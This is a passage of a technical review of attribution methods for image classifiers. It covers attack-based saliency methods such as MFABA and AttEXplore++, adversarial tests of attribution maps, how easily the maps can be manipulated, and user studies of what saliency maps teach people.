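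$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_i^{\,j} + g_i^{\,j+1}\big)\big(x_i^{\,j+1} - x_i^{\,j}\big)$$

Here x^j is the image after j steps and g^j is the gradient of the loss at x^j. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, the loss is L = a² + ab, and the attack takes two steps.

| Image (a, b) | Loss | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
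| (1.2, 1.1) | 2.76 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| (1.5, 1.1) | 3.90 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

In the first step, a moves by 0.2 with an average gradient of 3.25, which contributes 0.65, and b moves by 0.1 with an average gradient of 1.1, which contributes 0.11. In the second step, a moves by 0.3 with an average gradient of 3.8, which contributes 1.14, and b doesn't move. The scores are 1.79 for a and 0.11 for b, which add up to the 1.90 rise in the loss. Using the gradient at the start of each step instead of the average would give a total of 1.75.

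The match is exact because this loss is quadratic. On a real network the match is approximate, and averaging the two gradients reduces the error. Zhu and colleagues report that the error fell from 0.021 to 0.012 for an EfficientNet on ImageNet, and from 0.102 to 0.042 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

MFABA applies the calculation to probabilities because the raw score of the original class can rise even as another class overtakes it. In an example from the paper, the raw scores of three classes go from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The third class loses its lead although its score rises, so a map based on the raw score would assign credit with the wrong sign. The probability of the third class falls from 35.6 to 33.8 percent.

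MFABA usually needs 3 to 10 steps, while IG needs 30 to 200 gradient computations. Zhu and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 3090 graphics card, processing as many images at once as memory allowed. These are their ImageNet results for the version of MFABA that follows the full gradient, with speeds measured on ResNet-50.

| Method | Inception-v3, insertion / deletion | ResNet-50, insertion / deletion | VGG-16, insertion / deletion | Images per second |
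|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.279 / 0.045 | 0.144 / 0.039 | 0.102 / 0.030 | not reported |
| IG | 0.322 / 0.045 | 0.147 / 0.030 | 0.097 / 0.025 | 6.8 |
| BIG | 0.484 / 0.056 | 0.291 / 0.049 | 0.227 / 0.039 | 0.37 |
| AGI | 0.463 / 0.059 | 0.370 / 0.038 | 0.291 / 0.032 | 0.28 |
| MFABA | 0.541 / 0.063 | 0.324 / 0.057 | 0.286 / 0.041 | 51.6 |

MFABA was about 180 times as fast as AGI and 7.6 times as fast as IG. Its insertion score was the best on Inception-v3 and second to AGI's on the other two networks, but its deletion score was the worst in the table on all three. The paper doesn't state how many images these scores cover. Its title calls MFABA "more faithful". The insertion scores support that claim against IG and gradient saliency, but the deletion scores contradict it.

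On a linear classifier without pixel limits, these methods rank the pixels exactly as gradient saliency does. If every pixel moves by the same amount, each score is proportional to the size of the pixel's weight, and if the pixels move along the gradient, it is proportional to the weight squared. Any improvement over gradient saliency must therefore come from curvature along the attack path or from the smoothing effect of summing several gradients. A comparison with SmoothGrad, which smooths without an attack, would help separate these two effects, but the insertion and deletion table in the MFABA paper doesn't include SmoothGrad.

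### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network sometimes fools another. AttEXplore, a 2024 method, integrates gradients along attacks that favour such transferable examples, partly by altering the image's frequency content. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to AttEXplore++, which can use other transferable attacks. They reason that a single network's decision boundary is rough, so an ordinary attack may cross it at a point specific to that network.

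Transferability is a questionable goal when explaining one particular network. If the network's decision depends on a quirk that other networks lack, a faithful map should show that quirk. An attack selected for transfer may avoid it, much as ACE's diffusion filter can.

Zhu and colleagues compared 12 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks, two of which are vision transformers (MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16). Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

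| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.198 / 0.030 | 0.123 / 0.032 | 0.078 / 0.021 | 0.481 / 0.176 | 0.373 / 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 / 0.021 | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.141 / 0.013 | 0.643 / 0.112 | 0.428 / 0.035 |
| IG | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.069 / 0.016 | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.346 / 0.051 |
| BIG | 0.357 / 0.036 | 0.227 / 0.040 | 0.175 / 0.029 | 0.527 / 0.176 | 0.422 / 0.093 |
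| AGI | 0.423 / 0.042 | 0.379 / 0.045 | 0.273 / 0.031 | 0.608 / 0.166 | 0.425 / 0.069 |
| MFABA | 0.396 / 0.040 | 0.258 / 0.046 | 0.215 / 0.030 | 0.420 / 0.307 | 0.365 / 0.125 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461 / 0.029 | 0.412 / 0.031 | 0.303 / 0.021 | 0.588 / 0.129 | 0.472 / 0.061 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 / 0.050 | 0.438 / 0.035 | 0.349 / 0.024 | 0.637 / 0.175 | 0.498 / 0.080 |

The paper reports that AttEXplore++ improves on the other methods by 32.62 percent on average, but this figure covers only insertion. For each of five networks, the paper averages the gaps between AttEXplore++ and the 11 other methods, each as a share of AttEXplore++'s own score. These averages are 44.7, 50.5, 56.9, 17.4 and 26.2 percent. Their sum divided by six is 32.62, but the correct divisor is five, which gives 39.14 percent. Weak competitors also raise the average a lot. Over AttEXplore alone, the reported gain is 7.57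 percent, or 9.08 percent with the correct divisor.

AttEXplore++ had worse deletion scores than IG and AttEXplore on all five networks. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main metric because adversarial artefacts can improve deletion scores, a concern that also applies to attack-based maps.

SmoothGrad had better deletion scores than every attack-based method on all five networks. It also had the best insertion score on MaxViT-T, although the paper describes AttEXplore++ as superior on all models. But on the three convolutional networks, the attack-based methods mostly had much higher insertion scores than SmoothGrad, so smoothing alone doesn't account for those scores.

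The claim that transferability improves the maps is also weaker than it seems. Zhu and colleagues ran AttEXplore with nine attacks but didn't report how often each attack's examples fooled a second network. The momentum attack MIM, which was designed to transfer better, had a lower insertion score than plain PGD on four of the five networks. The two best attacks overall were MIG, which computes integrated gradients at every step, and GRA, which uses gradients from random points around the current image. Both average many gradients, which could help whether or not their examples transfer. Zhu and colleagues also selected the best attack for each network using the same kind of scores that they report in the main comparison. The paper gives no running times.

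Comparisons by researchers with no stake in a method are more informative, and this table includes some for BIG and AGI, which nobody on the AttEXplore++ team worked on. Both beat IG on insertion on all three convolutional networks, as in earlier papers, but IG beat both on deletion. MFABA did worse in the AttEXplore++ paper than in earlier results, even though four of MFABA's inventors co-wrote that paper. Its insertion score on Inception-v3 fell from 0.541 to 0.396, and on MaxViT-T it did worse than IG and gradient saliency on both insertion and deletion.

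The insertion score of gradient saliency varies even more between papers. On Inception-v3, it is 0.537 in the AGI paper, 0.279 in the MFABA paper and 0.198 in the AttEXplore++ paper. One possible cause is that some researchers ranked pixels by the signed gradient and others by its absolute value. Such differences are larger than many of the gains these papers report.

### What the attack leaves to choose

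Attack paths solve the problem of black pixels, because an attack can brighten a black pixel and the pixel can then receive a score. In an example from the AGI paper, IG missed the shaded body of an elephant, while AGI highlighted it. But the reference image still depends on how someone sets up the attack. For the three-pixel classifier from the first section, with values 0, 2 and 5 and a margin of 3a + b + 0c, IG's formula gives these scores:

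| How the reference is chosen | Reference image | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest l2 perturbation | −0.6, 1.8, 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest l-infinity perturbation | −0.5, 1.5, 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest l2 perturbation within the pixel range | 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the margin of 2, but the choice of norm changes how much larger a's attribution is than b's, and enforcing the pixel range makes b's larger. The path makes no difference here because the classifier is linear.

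The strength of the attack matters too. On CIFAR-10, BIG's reference images were on average 0.412 from the originals when Wang and colleagues used PGD alone, and 0.120 when they added a second attack. PGD alone therefore often missed much closer adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded for only 72.1 percent of images. For the rest, BIG used PGD's last image as the boundary point, even though it was still on the original side of the boundary.

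The step size and stopping rule have a similar influence. AGI stops after a maximum number of steps even if it hasn't reached the target class, and MFABA stops at the first change of class. AttEXplore++ allows pixel values to change by up to 16 out of 255. Zhu and colleagues tried limits of 8, 16 and 24, and found that larger limits usually improved insertion scores but worsened them for the original AttEXplore on convolutional networks. *ABE* (2025), which presents a framework for such methods, faults AGI for relying on targeted attacks against a single network and MFABA for using a basic iterative attack. The MIG attack brings back the original problem because it computes integrated gradients at each step, and these need their own reference image.

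Wang and colleagues found that IG and BIG maps were much closer on robust networks. The average l2 distance between them fell from 17.07 on the ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.69 on a robust one. Robust networks' smaller gradients may explain some of that drop, because the distance isn't scaled to the size of the maps.

Unlike a black image, which is far from any photograph, an adversarial example may be too close to the original to be a useful reference. BIG's reference images for the ordinary ResNet-50 were on average 0.548 from the originals, a typical change of about a third of one shade in 255 when spread over 150,528 pixel values. An attribution map built on such a reference explains the difference between the photograph and a copy that no person could tell apart from it. The map can be faithful to the network's behaviour near the image, but it doesn't show what the network would do without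 the dog or the elephant.

Local Attribution, another 2024 method, keeps the path even more local by combining attacks with exploration close to the image, and aims to reduce the effect of uninformative intermediate images. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that an ideal method would use every possible reference and path, but that collecting them all is nearly impossible.

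### Changing the end point or changing the path

Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², picks a photograph of another class and changes the original image step by step until its features in the network's last hidden layer resemble those of the photograph. It follows gradients as an attack does but does not limit the total change, so the path can move far from the original image. IG² then sums the gradients of the original class's score along this path to produce an attribution map, and averages the maps from several photographs.

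The function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), which equals 3 at (3, 3), shows why the path can matter. On the straight line to (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG gives x₂ a score of zero. The IG² path first lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal, then lowers both inputs and ends at (0, 1), so x₂ also receives a nonzero score.

Zhuo and Ge tested IG² on ImageNet with Inception-v3. Their scores resemble insertion and deletion but aren't comparable with those in the tables above.

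| Method | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Deleting pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.467 | 0.209 |
| IG, black reference | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| IG² | 0.656 | 0.115 |

IG² clearly beat IG on both scores. Expected Gradients, which integrates along straight lines from ordinary photographs, did equally well on deletion, so the deletion gain doesn't require an attack-like path.

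A separate experiment on maps of faulty semiconductor wafers changed the end point and the path one at a time. IG with a black reference scored 0.829 for adding pixels and 0.061 for deleting them. Using the end point of IG² but keeping the straight line gave 0.842 and 0.041, and also following the IG² path gave 0.898 and 0.036. The new end point accounted for most of the improvement in deletion, and the path for most of the improvement in adding pixels.

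IG² doesn't remove the reference problem either. Zhuo and Ge call the choice of reference photograph "a major hyperparameter". Photographs from closely related classes gave cleaner but less complete maps. They worked better when the image contained distracting objects, while photographs from unrelated classes worked better when the image had a plain background.

Other recent methods use image generators to design the path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, reviewed several and found that most change the reference image and the path together:

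- MA-GIG builds a path in the compressed representation of an image generator and converts each point back into an image.
- DDPath follows a diffusion model from noise towards the image. Its published algorithm leaves out the length of each step, so the scores no longer add up to the difference in class score.
- DiffIG trains its guidance on the same kind of insertion and deletion score that it later reports. Without the guidance, it kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score.
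- OTFlowSHAP follows an optimal-transport flow, which moves noise to images at the lowest total cost. Kavak and Wachinger prove that, with squared distance as the cost, the exact version of this path is a straight line, which makes the method IG with a different reference.

Curving the path between two fixed end points does not change the total score. It can only shift credit between pixels that interact. In the MFABA example, a straight line from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.1) would assign 1.775 to a and 0.125 to b, instead of 1.79 and 0.11, entirely because of the product ab.

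Their experiments, published in November 2026, covered ImageNet photographs, pets and flowers, with a ResNet-50 and a transformer on each. They generated curved paths with two image generators, then straightened the paths without changing the end points. Nine metrics and six combinations of dataset and network allowed 48 comparisons for each generator. With a diffusion model, the straight path was significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With the second generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no significant difference in the other 25.

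Kavak and Wachinger then replaced the generator with random noise and drew a straight line from the noise to the image. This straight path beat the diffusion paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and lost none. Against PixelDiT, it won 23 and lost 5. Averaging over 16 noise images gave a deletion score of 0.090 and an insertion score of 0.458, compared with 0.264 and 0.277 for IG with a black reference. The averaged version ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics, but required about 1,600 gradient computations per image.

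The deletion and insertion tests may exaggerate the advantage over black-reference IG. In earlier tests, IG did poorly when the replacement value differed from its reference. These tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which for photographs is usually close to mid-grey, and the noise images also average to mid-grey. The comparison of straight and curved paths avoids this problem because both used the same end points.

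None of the 15 methods integrates along an attack, so the November experiments don't settle whether AGI or MFABA benefits from its curved path. The same control would take little compute. It would keep each attack's end point, integrate along the straight line to it instead, and compare both paths with averaged noise references at an equal number of gradient computations. The AttEXplore++ comparison includes Expected Gradients, which averages over many references, but that version may not have been working properly. Its insertion and deletion scores on Inception-v3 were 0.304 and 0.301, and a random order of pixels would also give nearly equal scores if both tests used the same replacement value.

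## Adversarial perturbations as a test of attribution maps

Researchers can also use an adversarial perturbation to test attribution maps made by other methods. They know which pixels they changed and that the change altered the classifier's decision, so they know in advance at least part of what a correct map should show. Woods and colleagues compared maps with a perturbation spread over a whole chest X-ray, but later experiments controlled where the perturbation fell or removed it a few pixels at a time.

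### Finding the perturbed segments

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, tested 13 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. Four were LIME, gradient saliency, IG and guided backpropagation, a form of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The other nine were smoothed versions of the three gradient-based methods. The main test had four steps:

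1. Run PGD until the network gives a randomly chosen wrong class.
2. Divide the image into segments and use the explanation method to rank them by their importance to the wrong class.
3. Copy the perturbation from the top three segments onto the clean image, leaving the rest untouched.
4. Check whether the decision changes.

The share of images whose class changes is the label-flip rate. To rank segments with a pixel-level map, Hoedt and colleagues averaged the absolute scores inside each segment. They used 5,000 images and divided each one in two ways, into 16 equal squares and into about 11 irregular segments of similar colour. These are the label-flip rates, in percent:

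| Network | LIME, irregular | Gradient saliency, irregular | IG, irregular | LIME, squares | Gradient saliency, squares | IG, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| VGG-16 | 55.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 15.0 |

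LIME had a clear lead with irregular segments, but almost none with squares. Segment size may explain this. LIME scores a segment by the effect of hiding all of it, which favours large segments, and large segments also contain more of the perturbation. Averaging a gradient map within each segment removes the advantage of size in the scoring. With irregular segments, smoothing gradient saliency with SmoothGrad raised its rate on ResNet-50 from 27.1 to 34.3 percent, but lowered it on AlexNet from 57.8 to 54.3 percent.

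Hoedt and colleagues conclude that simpler networks such as AlexNet are easier to explain. However, they allowed perturbations twice as large on AlexNet as on the other networks, which could also have raised its rates.

A low label-flip rate doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because PGD spreads its changes over the whole image and there may be no three segments that would change the decision. As a control, Hoedt and colleagues picked the segments where the perturbation was largest. On images, the explanation methods mostly matched or beat this control, but it was probably weak, because PGD moves pixels in equal steps and so the perturbation is about equally large everywhere. Trying every combination of three segments would give a better baseline, and with 16 squares there are only 560.

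Hoedt and colleagues used a more demanding control in a parallel experiment on sound. They applied LIME to a network that detects singing in short music excerpts, and their attack also kept the perturbation's l2 norm small. Perturbing LIME's top three segments changed the decision for 32 percent of excerpts with singing and 41 percent of those without. Choosing segments by perturbation size changed the decision more often for almost any number of segments.

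In another test, the correct answer is closer to being known. Hoedt and colleagues kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five segments where it was largest, and selected the cases where these alone changed the decision. With one perturbed segment, LIME found it in fewer than half of 52 music excerpts. Guessing among the 20 segments would succeed 5 percent of the time, so LIME possibly did far better than chance. On Inception-v3, all 13 methods missed a single perturbed segment in most images, and they rarely found every segment when there were three or five.

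These misses are stronger evidence against LIME than against gradient saliency. Hiding the one perturbed segment removes the whole perturbation, so LIME should give that segment a high score unless hiding another segment disrupts the wrong answer just as much. Gradient saliency measures the effect of further small changes, so a pixel that the attack has already changed need not have a large gradient.

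Hoedt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Göpfert and colleagues, who confined attacks to one region of an image and measured how many of each map's highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. LIME did best in that experiment too. Hoedt and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to gradient maps, whose highest-scoring pixels are often scattered even when they are densest in the attacked region.

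### Maps that look the same after an attack

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, used three adversarial attacks on ImageNet photographs and compared VGG-16's attribution maps before and after. Each map explained the class the network predicted for that version of the image. For every attribution method except their own, the two maps looked the same even though the prediction had changed.

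Gu and Tresp acknowledge that this could be an advantage, because the map still identifies the object despite the attack. But they argue that a map should reflect the network's decision, so a different decision should produce a different map.

A linear classifier shows why attribution maps can be similar before and after an attack and still be faithful. The margin of the three-pixel classifier has a gradient of 3, 1 and 0 for any image, so an attack doesn't change gradient saliency at all. IG scores do change, but the change can be too small to see on a heat map. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, changing each input by one shade shifts each IG score by only about 0.00004, but these changes add up to the whole shift of almost 6 in the class score.

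Nobody looking at the two maps would notice that the decision had changed, so the objection is right about what a viewer can learn. The more favourable reading needs separate evidence that the network still relies on the object, because a method that mostly traces edges would also produce two similar maps. Gu and Tresp cite earlier work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

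Their own method starts with guided-backpropagation maps for two classes. It divides each colour channel by its total, subtracts one map from the other and keeps the positive values. For a clean photograph of a dog, the map marked the head. After the attack, it marked the background and parts of the body. When an attack on a photograph of a vulture failed, the map stayed on the head. When another attack changed the classifier's answer to "kite", the map moved to the wings.

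Gu and Tresp also altered the top-ranked pixels of attacked images, and the network recovered more of its accuracy when the pixels were ranked by their maps than by the others. This supports the claim that their maps find pixels the attack depends on. The gain may come mainly from the subtraction, because an attack works by changing the difference between two class scores, and the other maps explained only one score.

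### Undoing an attack instead of deleting pixels

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, propose replacing deletion with an attack that changes each pixel value by only one shade. Their test works as follows:

1. Use the fast gradient sign method to move every pixel value up or down by 1 out of 255, and skip images that the attack doesn't misclassify.
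2. Restore the original pixels in the order given by the attribution map, highest-ranked first.
3. Record the probability of the original class after each step, and compute the area under the curve. A high area is good.

The experiments used all 15 combinations of three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks, and the scores below are averages over them. The paper counts 16 attribution maps, but two of these, a random map and the output of the Canny edge detector, are controls that don't use the network. Recipro-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't need gradients.

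| Map | Undoing the attack (higher is better) | Insertion from a blurred image (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.273 |
| IG | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| Canny edges | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

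SmoothGrad ranked first, followed by gradient saliency. The new score ranked the controls correctly in all 15 combinations, with the random map last and the edge detector second to last. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two combinations and on average scored it better than Grad-CAM. This is good evidence against using deletion alone.

This result is weaker evidence that SmoothGrad is the best map, because the attack comes from the gradient. Undoing the change to a pixel lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the size of that pixel's gradient, so the best order for restoring pixels is close to gradient saliency's order. In the three-pixel classifier, ignoring the pixel range, lowering a and b by 0.6 each takes the margin from 2 to −0.4. Restoring a first raises the margin to 1.4, while restoring b first raises it only to 0.2. Gradient saliency ranks a first, so it wins this test,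 whereas IG won the deletion test with black. Robustness-S_r favours gradients for a similar reason.

Nieradzik and colleagues repeated the experiments with PGD and saw no change in the ranking. But their PGD attack also followed the sign of the gradient and had the same one-shade limit, so using PGD doesn't remove the bias.

They also point to the smoothness of their curves. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7 percent of steps, whereas insertion and deletion curves moved in the expected direction in only 65 to 67 percent. However, the attack changes pixels in a direction that lowers the probability, so undoing almost any change should raise it, whichever map sets the order. Rankings also agreed slightly better across the 15 combinations than under blurred insertion, with an average rank correlation of 0.466 compared with 0.432. But a test with a constant bias towards gradients would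 also give consistent rankings.

Nieradzik and colleagues warn that their score fails when a decision depends on the absence of an object, because there would be no region to attack. This seems too pessimistic, since an attack can add a stroke to an empty background, as in Hsieh and colleagues' example of a handwritten 1.

Whether SmoothGrad ranks first also depends on the test. Myana, Jha and Wu (November 2026) compared six methods on six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on every network.

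### How easily the maps themselves change

An attack can also target the map and leave the prediction alone. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual geometric explanation. In a piecewise linear network, the class score changes continuously as the image changes, but the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the boundary to the next. A small step over a boundary can therefore change the gradient map abruptly while hardly affecting the score. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* gives the corresponding formula for a smooth network:

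$$\Delta\phi \approx H\,\Delta x$$

Here Δφ is the change in the gradient map, Δx is the change in the image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. For a linear classifier H is zero, so no perturbation can change the map.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the network's weights or gradients. Their method picks a photograph that the network confidently assigns to the runner-up class and computes its attribution map. It then blends the photograph's highest-scoring pixel values faintly into the original image. They measured the sum of the absolute changes in the original image's map as a percentage of the map's total. If that total stays the same, the maximum is 200 percent. These results are for a blend of 3 percent, using the top tenth of the positively scored values:

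| Network and map | Map change from the attack | Map change from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient saliency | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, IG | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| ViT-B/16, gradient saliency | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16, IG | 37.9% | 13.1% |

The attack changed the network's confidence in the original class by only about one percentage point on average. On ResNet-18, random noise changed the maps nearly as much as the attack did, so their instability doesn't depend on a carefully designed attack. On the transformer, the choice of pixels mattered much more. This measure compares maps pixel by pixel, so it can show a large change in a speckled map even if a viewer would still see the same region highlighted.

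Myana and colleagues searched for perturbations that changed the map most without changing the predicted class. They divided the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image. For IG, the median ratio ranged from 41 to 117 across the six networks. At a ratio of 41, changing the image by 1 percent changes the map by 41 percent. These figures are lower bounds on the worst case, because a better search might find a larger change.

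Their own method, ERIG, had much lower ratios, between 1 and 14. It spreads credit across pixels according to their squared gradients, and a temperature controls how evenly. At a very high temperature every pixel gets nearly the same credit, which makes the map stable but useless. Faithfulness scores peaked at an intermediate temperature, so more stability doesn't always make a map more faithful. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) likewise treats Max-Sensitivity, a common measure of how much a map changes, as measuring robustness rather than correctness.

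Researchers have done much less to test the stability of maps derived from adversarial perturbations. Neither Pesce and colleagues nor Myana and colleagues included a stability test. *ABE* describes MFABA as more stable on adversarial samples and AttEXplore as more resistant to noise, but the insertion and deletion scores usually reported for these methods don't measure either property. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that its maps changed less than IG's under attacks aimed at IG, but its path follows the geometry of the training data rather than an attack. Hsieh and colleagues did test Greedy-AS on handwritten digits, and its top pixels changed more than those of gradient saliency or IG.

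*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin, 2022) tested counterfactual explanations on five datasets outside image classification. Unfavourable changes in a person's circumstances often made the recommended action much harder or even impossible. Accounting for robustness when searching for counterfactuals largely avoided this. The study tested whether the advice still works after such changes, rather than whether an attribution map stays the same.

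*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposes a measure that would suit images better, the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a slightly changed copy. Restarting PGD can change a PGD-based map even when the image stays the same, so before applying the measure to such a map, researchers would have to rerun the attack on the unchanged image from several random starts and measure that variation as a control.

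## What people learn from standard saliency maps

A saliency map can score well on every automatic test even if its viewer learns nothing from it. To find out what people learn from maps, researchers give them a task and usually compare their performance with and without maps. Some ask people to guess the classifier's output (a prediction task). Others ask them to spot its errors, work out what it relies on, or just say which map they prefer.

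Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that measured human performance. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm. These figures overlap because one study can report different results for different conditions. Only 53 percent of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. Müller concluded that the task mattered a great deal, while the choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little.

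### Predicting the output on new images

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it. The 64 participants had a technical background. The network was a VGG-16 that detected 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs, and the researchers deliberately left it imperfect.

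Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's results, and wrote down which features they thought the network was sensitive to. Half of the participants saw an LRP map beside each example. Half of each group also saw the class scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

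People who saw saliency maps got 60.7 percent of their predictions right, compared with 55.1 percent for people who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs, and the maps explained only about 6 percent of the variation between participants. Class scores had no significant effect, and confidence was similar in all groups.

The maps had a much larger effect on the features people named. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or an outline, made up 83.9 percent of the answers with maps and 54.6 percent without. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned the legs, tail and belly more often than people who didn't, and the background and colour less often.

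Even 60.7 percent is a poor result for these photographs. The network classified ten of the 14 as containing the animal, six correctly and four incorrectly, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71.4 percent. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the network had also classified nine of every 12 examples as containing the animal.

Across all groups, people correctly predicted 79.4 percent of the network's correct detections, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the errors, 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses. These figures are consistent with the overall averages if they describe only the group that saw maps. In that case, almost all of the maps' benefit was in helping people predict the network's errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their study design doesn't support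 firm conclusions about types of error.

They suggest several reasons why noticing features helped so little. When the network misses an object, the map usually highlights almost nothing. Saliency maps also can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as contrast. And a person who knows that the network uses a horse's legs still has to guess how far the score will fall when the legs are hidden.

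### When the same task becomes easier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits, but only on some datasets. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed responses from about 240 people for each of three datasets. Each participant studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice with other images. One control group saw no maps at any stage, and another studied maps that marked visually striking regions without using the network.

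The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, the second separated two plant families by their leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the animal tasks, half of the images shown were ones the network got wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the species. The scores below are each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps.

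| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky network's answers 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly with that network. On the leaves, only gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and IG helped significantly. Colin and colleagues think this is because coarse maps suit large features, such as a snowy background, while detailed maps suit fine ones, such as a leaf's veins or edge. If so, it would be unwise to choose one "best" map for all networks.

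No map helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the network uses the ears of both species, highlighting the ears doesn't show which ear shape the network associates with kit foxes. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked. The fox patches were generally the most alike, and maps were less useful where the patches were more similar.

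However, the measurements don't support a strict cut-off. IG's leaf patches had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above the highest value for the foxes, but IG still helped people with the leaves.

### Finding what the network relies on

The husky example is a case of bias detection, the use for which Müller found the most consistent benefits. A map can be enough to reveal a bias when it highlights something the network shouldn't rely on. In one study in the review, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. Maps helped with background shortcuts, but not when the fault was wrong training labels or reset weights. In another study, people could tell from Grad-CAM maps that a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, but did no better than chance with IG.

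Maps can also mislead people about what matters to a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment with networks that could use either the object in a photograph or a caption printed on it. Fifty people looked at two kinds of saliency map and judged whether the object or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other led them to the wrong one, so the 52 percent average doesn't mean that they ignored the maps.

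### Spotting the classifier's errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence score, and most also saw one kind of explanation. After a pilot study, the researchers dropped gradient saliency, IG and SHAP because the maps were too noisy to be useful, but kept Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation. They also added a map that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the input image.

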